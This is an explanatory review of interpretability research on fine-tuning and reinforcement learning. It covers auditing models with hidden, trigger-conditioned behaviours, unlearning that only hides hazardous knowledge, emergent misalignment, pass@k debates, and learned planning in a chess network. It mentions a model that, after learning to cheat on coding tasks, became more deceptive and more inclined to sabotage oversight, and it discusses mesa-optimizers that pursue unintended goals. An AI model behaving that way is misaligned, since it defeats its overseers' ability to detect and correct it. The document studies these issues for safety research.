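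Researchers tested whether access to the changes fine-tuning makes inside a model helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the results. The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 58 of the models had hidden behaviours. With only the models' outputs, the auditor was right 40% of the time. This rose to 61% when it could also steer each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% with neuron readings. One model was trained to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings found it in all three attempts.

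The neurons' old meanings helped the auditor, and they would have been little use if fine-tuning had given the neurons new ones. This supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons, though that is reuse at a fairly low level. The toxicity study had already found that training left the neurons' output vectors almost unchanged. Training does change when neurons fire and in which combinations, and a new combination of old neurons could still compute something new.

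In the same study, Shone and Dunlap took public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, even when their scores on an ordinary multiple-choice test had dropped. Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion by retraining models, and the wrappers in small networks show the same gap between what a network computes and what it outputs. However, ranking a right answer first is easier than producing it unprompted, and the other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge.

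### Why good values often stay narrow

Training on good examples often affects a model's behaviour less widely than training on a few thousand bad answers can. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

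In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits. When the researchers instead trained models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the test put the models themselves in the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

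Part of the contrast comes from judging the two findings by different standards. Emergent misalignment counts as broad even though only 6% of answers on the larger set of questions were misaligned, while a developer whose training improved 6% of a model's answers would call it a failure. The two findings are compatible if the effects of both kinds of training spread unevenly and people notice small harms more than small improvements.

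But some training clearly spreads further than other training, and several things seem to matter.

**What the data imply about the speaker.** Insecure code with no explanation suggests a careless or malicious author, while the same code in a security course does not. If the model represents the kind of person who would write the training text, and uses this representation on every topic, training will have a broad effect. Training a model to explain ethical choices might work for the same reason, because the explanations reveal more about the speaker's values than the choices do. Nadaf tried to reproduce the contrast between the two kinds of code in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the results fit this account poorly. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. A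 more sensitive measure showed the expected difference at the first training step, but it was small.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of harmful data over four fields instead of one. This produced more broad misalignment than adding up the separate effects would predict. A model trained on a single field can lower its loss by learning something specific to that field, but a general change becomes more useful when the data cover four.

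After narrow fine-tuning, a model's answers are more misaligned on some questions than on others, and this variation depends partly on the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training and test prompts in partly the same directions.

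Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. By contrast, Soligo and colleagues (2026) used a KL-divergence penalty to look for fine-tuning directions that avoid broad misalignment. There may therefore be a narrow solution that ordinary training rarely reaches.

These factors suggest why good examples often have less effect. A chat model already answers as a well-meaning assistant. Bad advice conflicts with that persona in every example, so shifting the persona lowers the loss on all of them. Good advice mostly fits the persona already, so the model is left to learn the details of the particular cases. The 200 harmless examples that reversed emergent misalignment fit this explanation, since that model's persona had already shifted and could shift back. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation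 directly, and it would not account for why explanations and stories work better than plain examples.

### Are the test models too easy to read?

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers deliberately changed using specially made data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained versions of two small models (about a billion parameters each) to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often.

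The most realistic method built the quirk into OLMo 2's original preference data and repeated that whole stage of training, rather than adding the quirk at the end. Another method, distillation, trained a fresh model with a different architecture on answers from a model that already had the quirk.

One test used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using them, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. Models that had the quirk included in their original training were also usually among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the documents used in ordinary narrow training are stylistically odd, and that the methods partly detect this oddness. The training data for a distilled model contains the quirk only in text written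 in another model's normal style.

Mixing in unrelated data worked for Minder and colleagues but was unreliable here. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. The rankings of the training methods also differed between quirks and between the two models. Shuffling the training data changed little, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

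Narrow training can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models, this time measuring how well they still did everything else. Two models with the false baking beliefs each expressed them in 71% of cases, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19, the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into word scores, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). With so few models, the training method could explain both the retained knowledge and the clearer logit lens results.

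Their remedy is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W_t

Here W₀ is the original model's weights and W_t is the fine-tuned model's. The model keeps the full quirk at q = 1 and returns to the original at q = 0. A value in between can keep much of the behaviour with less damage to everything else. They also found that preference tuning stayed closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did.

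These objections apply most to claims about how easily one can detect a change. The auditor's 75% success rate came mostly from publicly available test models, all of them LoRA adapters. Distilled models, or models with the behaviour mixed into earlier training, would be a harder test. The objections apply less to the evidence for persona features, which comes from interventions that changed the models' answers. It is unclear, though, whether ordinary training would activate those features as strongly. In the OpenAI study, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

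## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among them

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts, so the training may be no more than elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has, or to use it more often. But a long series of small selections can also build new abilities. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, started from random play and reached superhuman strength through reinforcement learning alone.

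### Counting attempts

Much of the dispute over language models rests on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 3% of the time will fail 64 times in a row with probability 0.97⁶⁴, or about 14%. Its pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is therefore about 86%. If the probability of success on each attempt is exactly zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

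Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones. They then calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer among four attempts, a random pair includes it half the time.

Training can raise a model's average score on one attempt and lower it on many. Here is an example with invented numbers:

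| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | 3% | 3% | 86% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times better on a single attempt, but it has lost problem B.

### The case for elicitation

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, sampling each model up to 1,024 times per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

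In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
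| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct solutions more frequent but added no fundamentally new reasoning.

Pass@k can detect when training expands a model's abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had a clearly higher pass@k than the base model across the values of k.

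The training algorithm offers an explanation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through the case of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ the standard deviation and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves 3% of the time yields a correct attempt in about 22% of groups. For a problem it solves 0.1% of the time, the figure is 0.8%. Training therefore mostly reinforces solutions that the model already finds fairly often.

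### Where the argument is weak

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that seemed guessable, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had a valid solution for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. In programming, where a lucky guess would hardly ever pass all the tests, the curves showed the same pattern.

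Even so, a solution judged "valid" can reach the right answer partly by luck. One of the two base-model solutions printed in the paper as examples uses a sound method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and elsewhere gets 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and the answer is correct.

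The number of attempts is also too small to establish that a model can't solve a problem. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the 95% upper confidence bound). This applies to both models, so the trained model may still solve some of the problems it appears to have lost, but less often than before.

A language model gives every token some probability, so p, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, is never exactly zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that randomly sampled tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, and they rely on keeping k, the number of samples, within a practical budget. But then the boundary of a model's ability depends on that budget. An untrained Go network also gives some probability to every legal move, yet we wouldn't say that it already contains AlphaGo Zero's strategies. For most purposes, training that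 raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in two creates an ability.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model found the trained model's solutions surprising. They used perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token) )

where P is the probability the base model gives each token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, much like the base model's most typical ones. This test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

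The training runs were short, and they did not always reduce coverage. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the new problems, three had slightly higher coverage than the base model at 256 attempts and three had slightly lower coverage. The results support the claim that a few hundred steps of this kind of training mostly make existing solutions more frequent, but they are weaker evidence about what much longer training could do.

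### Following features through training

Pass@k concerns outputs. To see what changed inside, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from a base model and all its later checkpoints. Every feature then stands for the same direction throughout training, and its drift is simply

Δ = average activation at the end − average activation at the start

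The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained for chat, so "base" here means the model before reinforcement learning. During 600 steps of training on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. The features that grew responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols around formulas. The ones that shrank responded to the things a problem was about, units and connecting words.

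This suggests that the model had mainly learned to format its answers. Du and colleagues checked this by scoring each answer with a strict score, which counts a correct answer only if it is inside the markers required for the reward, and a lenient score, which counts a correct answer with or without them. They also steered the original model by adding the directions of the features that had grown.

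| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with the right markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched the trained model on all three measures, within wide margins of error. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from better formatting, as did much of the gain Gan and Isola got by adding random noise to weights.

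Du and colleagues then tested whether a base model could already solve the problems that training fixed. In a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 school-level problems that the trained model got right and that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This is not very surprising, because its average success rate on these problems was 23.5% per attempt. The result fits elicitation, but it would probably have been the same if training had also added abilities for harder problems.

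The early plateau came from a learning rate that shrank towards zero. When the researchers resumed training at a constant rate for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose further, to 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Formatting can't explain the gain, but training could have raised the score on one attempt by making existing solutions more frequent.

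Another experiment counts against the simplest version of elicitation. Du and colleagues identified a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. The gains should have been similar if the original model had merely failed to switch these features on. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original model. Training seems to have changed what sustains the computation, and constantly forcing the features on does not have the same effect.

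Putting worked examples in the prompt is a less invasive way to elicit abilities, since it doesn't directly change weights or activations. The examples raised the original model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model reached without them. On MATH-500, which is harder, the original model's score rose only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. A prompt can therefore produce nearly all of the gain from training on easy problems and about a third of it on harder ones.

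The shared dictionary leaves roughly half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the method could miss new features in that half. The causal tests clearly worked only in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and were inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion.

### Strategies planted in advance

With an ordinary base model, nobody knows which strategies pretraining supplied. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by teaching the model strategies they had chosen. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. "Evaluation" problems give a starting number and a series of operations, and ask for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. "Inversion" problems give the operations and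 the result, and ask for the starting number.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems of two to five steps. One version learned to work forwards through the operations, which suits evaluation, and another learned to work backwards from the end, which suits inversion. A mixed version was trained on both methods, assigned at random. They then trained every version with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on those longer problems.

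| Method taught | Evaluation, before → after | Inversion, before → after | All, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backwards | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The mixed model learned within about 40 steps to use each method where it works. The models that started with only one method never learned the other, even though half of their training problems needed it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among the strategies that earlier training supplied.

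Reinforcement learning also improved the strategies themselves. The backwards model, which had only one strategy, went from 38.9% to 96.0% on long inversion problems. It improved only when the training problems were longer than those it had already learned; reinforcement learning on short problems made it slightly worse at long ones. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. The model can now reliably solve nine-step problems that it mostly failed before, but it uses the method it was taught.

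The experiment shows selection very clearly because its design allowed little else. The model had a narrow task, two complete methods and at most 1,000 steps of training. By contrast, a model pretrained on trillions of tokens has many fragments of methods, and reinforcement learning could combine them into a method that no single text contained.

### Base-model directions in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often backtrack by writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where this behavior comes from in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had already reported that adding a single direction to the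 activations of similar models, or subtracting it, can control such behaviors.

Ward and colleagues ran the base model and the reasoning model on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from shortly before each backtrack and subtracted the average over all the text. The resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack far more often, almost as much as adding its own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect.

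The direction increased backtracking more than several control directions did, although random noise also increased it somewhat. The effect did not come simply from making the word "wait" more likely. The direction was active in most text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

The base model therefore already had the signal but did not respond to it. Fine-tuning must have added or strengthened the connection between that signal and the response, so the new behaviour was built on an old representation. The training was supervised, however, and did not use reinforcement learning.

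Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two kinds of training directly. For each pair of models, they built a hybrid in four steps:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model, which sorted its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
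2. For each category they trained a direction that, added to the base model's activations, made it continue as the reasoning model would.
3. As the base model wrote, they ran the reasoning model alongside it and noted each point where the two predicted different next tokens.
4. At those points only, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and steered the base model with its direction.

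They then measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone and 11% for four trained by imitation. The fairest comparison is between models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the accuracy of the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, in that order.

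| Reasoning model | How it was trained | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 |

The hybrids of models trained by reinforcement learning needed steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues checked that each part of the steering mattered by altering one part at a time in two of these hybrids. Choosing a category at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions eliminated the benefit in the small model and cut it to 28% in the large one.

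From this they conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already carry out, while imitation also changes the steps themselves. The tests are good evidence that the directions and their timing both matter. But the hybrid always has the trained model's decisions about when to use each step, and making those decisions may be most of the skill. A student who can check a sum and start again, but never notices when to do either, can't yet solve hard problems. Even with this help, the 32-billion-parameter hybrid failed to close 40% of the gap on MATH500.

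The low recovery for imitation is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable directions in those models.

Timing could also explain why Du and colleagues gained so little by forcing features on. They steered the model constantly, whereas Venhoff and colleagues steered only at chosen moments. The models and features differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results suggest that reinforcement learning changes how a model controls its computations more than it changes the parts that make them up.

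### Forgetting under the two kinds of training

If reinforcement learning mostly reuses abilities the network already has, it should disturb the network less than supervised training does, and it does tend to move the weights less. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the same difference in circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. To find the attention heads that mattered in each version, they learned which heads they had to patch to change the answer.

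The original circuit had 297 heads. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept about 68% of them, and the supervised model kept 52%. The supervised model learned the new task faster but lost more of its other abilities, such as following instructions.

Much of this overlap would occur by chance, because each circuit contained about half of the model's heads. A random set of heads the size of the supervised model's circuit would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and one the size of the other model's circuit would include 51%. The supervised model is therefore only 6 points above chance, and the other model is 17 points above it. The other model still preserved more of the original circuit, but "52% preserved" greatly overstates how much the supervised model kept.

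The results are also harder to interpret because the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. If that model had lost much of the original circuit, either the later training restored some of it or the search for heads is noisy. Rojas Nunez and colleagues favour restoration because the overlap rose between the first and second pass through the data. Repeating the search on the same model would show how much noise to expect.

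Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original's. This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift in output probabilities predicted forgetting almost perfectly. Both results could be right, though, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the shift on the new task and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones.

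Activation patterns may also differ. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) scored the importance of connections in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being one model before and after a final stage of training. For a fair comparison, they used only mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved, with answers of similar length. In the three pairs where the model learned from its own fresh attempts, the average score usually rose, for example by 13% in a Mistral model on longer excerpts, and importance spread more evenly over the connections. In the fourth pair, where the final stage was preference tuning with DPO, the average score hardly changed.

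Zhang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning engages more pathways and strengthens their signals. But their score also depends on how sensitive the loss is to each connection, so it can rise even when activations don't get stronger. They also compared each model with its own supervised starting point, not with a copy that had received more supervised training. The result still suggests that learning from its own attempts affects a model differently than learning from fixed pairs of answers.

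### Longer training and combined skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities would be a model that learns, from rewards alone, to solve problems that its base model almost never solves. Several of these papers cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as a case where prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found only selection and improvement in their own experiments, and they consider how such expansion happens to be perhaps the most important open question.

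Cai and colleagues expanded the range of problems that models could solve by combining reinforcement learning with a few solutions from a stronger model. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find its limit, then fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ten just within reach and ten just beyond it. Next they applied reinforcement learning, and they repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

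The teacher's solutions are a confound, because Yue and colleagues found that imitation alone can widen coverage. But about 60 worked solutions are far fewer than developers use for distillation. The experiment suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes partly from problems on which every attempt fails, and that a few examples can be enough to start learning on those problems.

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. The evidence on this conflicts:

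- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on those skills but did not reliably carry over to problems that combine them. Training on greatest common divisors and on roots of polynomials gave no improvement on problems that need both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the answer to one is needed for the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.
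- Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning extended chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the supervised examples had already included chains of two. Without them, it achieved nothing. They point out that this is at odds with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately.

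The gain on chains of three may not require a new skill, since greater reliability at each step would be enough. If a model must get three independent problems right in a row, a gain from 40.3% to 69.4% on the chain corresponds to a gain from 74% to 89% on each problem. The failures show that a model can have the component skills and still not combine them. When training does produce the combination, the skills the model already had are therefore only part of the explanation.

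### Why frontier results don't settle it

Most of these internal studies use small open models. The causal tests of features and the experiments with planted strategies used models with 1.5 billion parameters, the comparison of attention heads used one with 3 billion, and even the largest hybrids have only 32 billion. Larger models may have more abilities to elicit, and they may also learn more from a reward.

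In the experiments above, a model reads one prompt, writes one answer and receives one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training in which a model acts over many steps, uses tools and receives new observations. Such a model can learn from facts and errors that it would never have generated alone. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might overcome the limit they found.

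In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system can't have copied the proof from its training text. Results like this from the leading laboratories might seem to answer whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among them.

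Even if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the trained model may still produce new mathematics, as long as the base model could have produced it in a feasible number of attempts. Frontier systems also differ from their base models in ways other than reinforcement learning. They may have had supervised training on reasoning, and they may use tools, long computations and many parallel attempts. When a program can check the answers, many attempts can make a rare success dependable. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, 50,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

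Such a proof shows what the whole system can do. Finding out what reinforcement learning contributed would require running the base model on the same problem, with the same tools, checker and number of attempts. The base model may be bad at using tools, so a fair test would also need a version of it with just enough supervised training to use them.

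## Evidence for search and planning inside trained networks

When a system samples 50,000 proofs and keeps one that a checker accepts, the search happens outside the network, in a program that people wrote. A network might also learn to search within its own layers while it computes a single move or word.

### One maze, four kinds of computation

Suppose a network steers a robot through a maze. At a fork, the exit is 9 steps away through the right corridor and 14 through the left, and the robot turns right. At least four kinds of computation in the network could produce that turn.

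A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present situation directly to an action. For example, the network might turn right because the right-hand corridor is wider and wide corridors usually led out of its training mazes.

Goal-directed computation depends on where the goal is. If the robot can sense a draught from the exit, the network might steer it towards the stronger draught at every fork. Moving the exit would then change the robot's turns, even though the network never represents a later step.

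Planning means representing a future action or output in advance and using that representation to choose the steps that lead there. At the fork, the network's activations might already represent a left turn four steps later, and this might cause the network to turn right to get there. The network could do this by recalling the route, without evaluating any others.

With search, the network would generate both routes as candidates, estimate their lengths as 9 and 14 steps, and take the shorter one.

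The right turn looks the same in all four cases, but researchers can tell the cases apart by intervening on the network. Erasing the representation of the later left turn should disrupt the planned route but not the heuristic. Raising the internal estimate for the right-hand route from 9 steps to 20 should make a searching network turn left.

### Where the concern comes from

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a trained network could itself be an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no such search, so it isn't an optimizer. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained network that is itself an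 optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

The network's objective may differ from the one its developers intended. If the exits in the training mazes were always green, a network that searches for routes to green things would do perfectly in training. In a maze with a green cupboard, the same search could efficiently find a route to the cupboard instead of the exit.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. Selection tries out options and gets feedback on each, and only the final choice matters. Control takes a single path on which every step matters. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by correcting each deviation, without trying out alternatives. A chess program does both, since every move it plays counts and it chooses each one by examining many. Demski considers search the best known way to build a powerful controller,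 but thinks a system can become agent-like without it.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables, with methods in between that calculate an answer more or less directly. Demski argues that a network without search is just as worrying if it steers just as effectively towards a bad outcome. Explicit objectives still matter, in Demski's view, because there is little reason to expect the mistakes of a network without one to all serve the same wrong goal.

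Real networks may well mix heuristics and search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of careful calculation. On this view, researchers should expect a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like abilities, and no separate search module.

The design of transformers gives some support to this view. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a transformer can take to produce one token. The layers also have separate weights, so the transformer would have to relearn an evaluation procedure in every layer that uses it. It can take more consecutive steps by writing out its reasoning, because it can then build on what it has already written.

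NicholasKees and janus also warn that learned search may be hard to recognise. A chess player often looks for threats to deal with before considering particular moves, and a network might do something similar. Failing to find a list of candidate moves inside the network would therefore be weak evidence against search.

### Future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. In a single pass, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a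 move on the square where the piece would land.

To find positions that require looking ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. This is the third move, counting each player's turn as one.

The researchers then patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square and one layer at a time. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They measured how far each patch lowered the log odds of the correct first move, which for a probability p are

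log odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The other two squares expected to matter were the first move's landing square and the altered square. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

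One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information to the present decision by copying it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This did much more damage than setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together.

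Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would be on the third move's landing square and blocked the information they carry away from that square. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. The network seems to work out what the piece could do from its future square. This is the closest this study comes to showing evaluation.

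Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. Apart from a constant, it gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

where h_y is the activation at square y, h₁ is the activation at the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. The highest score is the prediction. This imitates the way an attention head matches queries with keys. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

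The patching and the probe are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, so these results are not evidence of search.

The result may also be specific to certain positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. Leela's training may also encourage look-ahead, because the network learned from data that an earlier version had produced with explicit search, and so had to reach the results of a long calculation in a short one.

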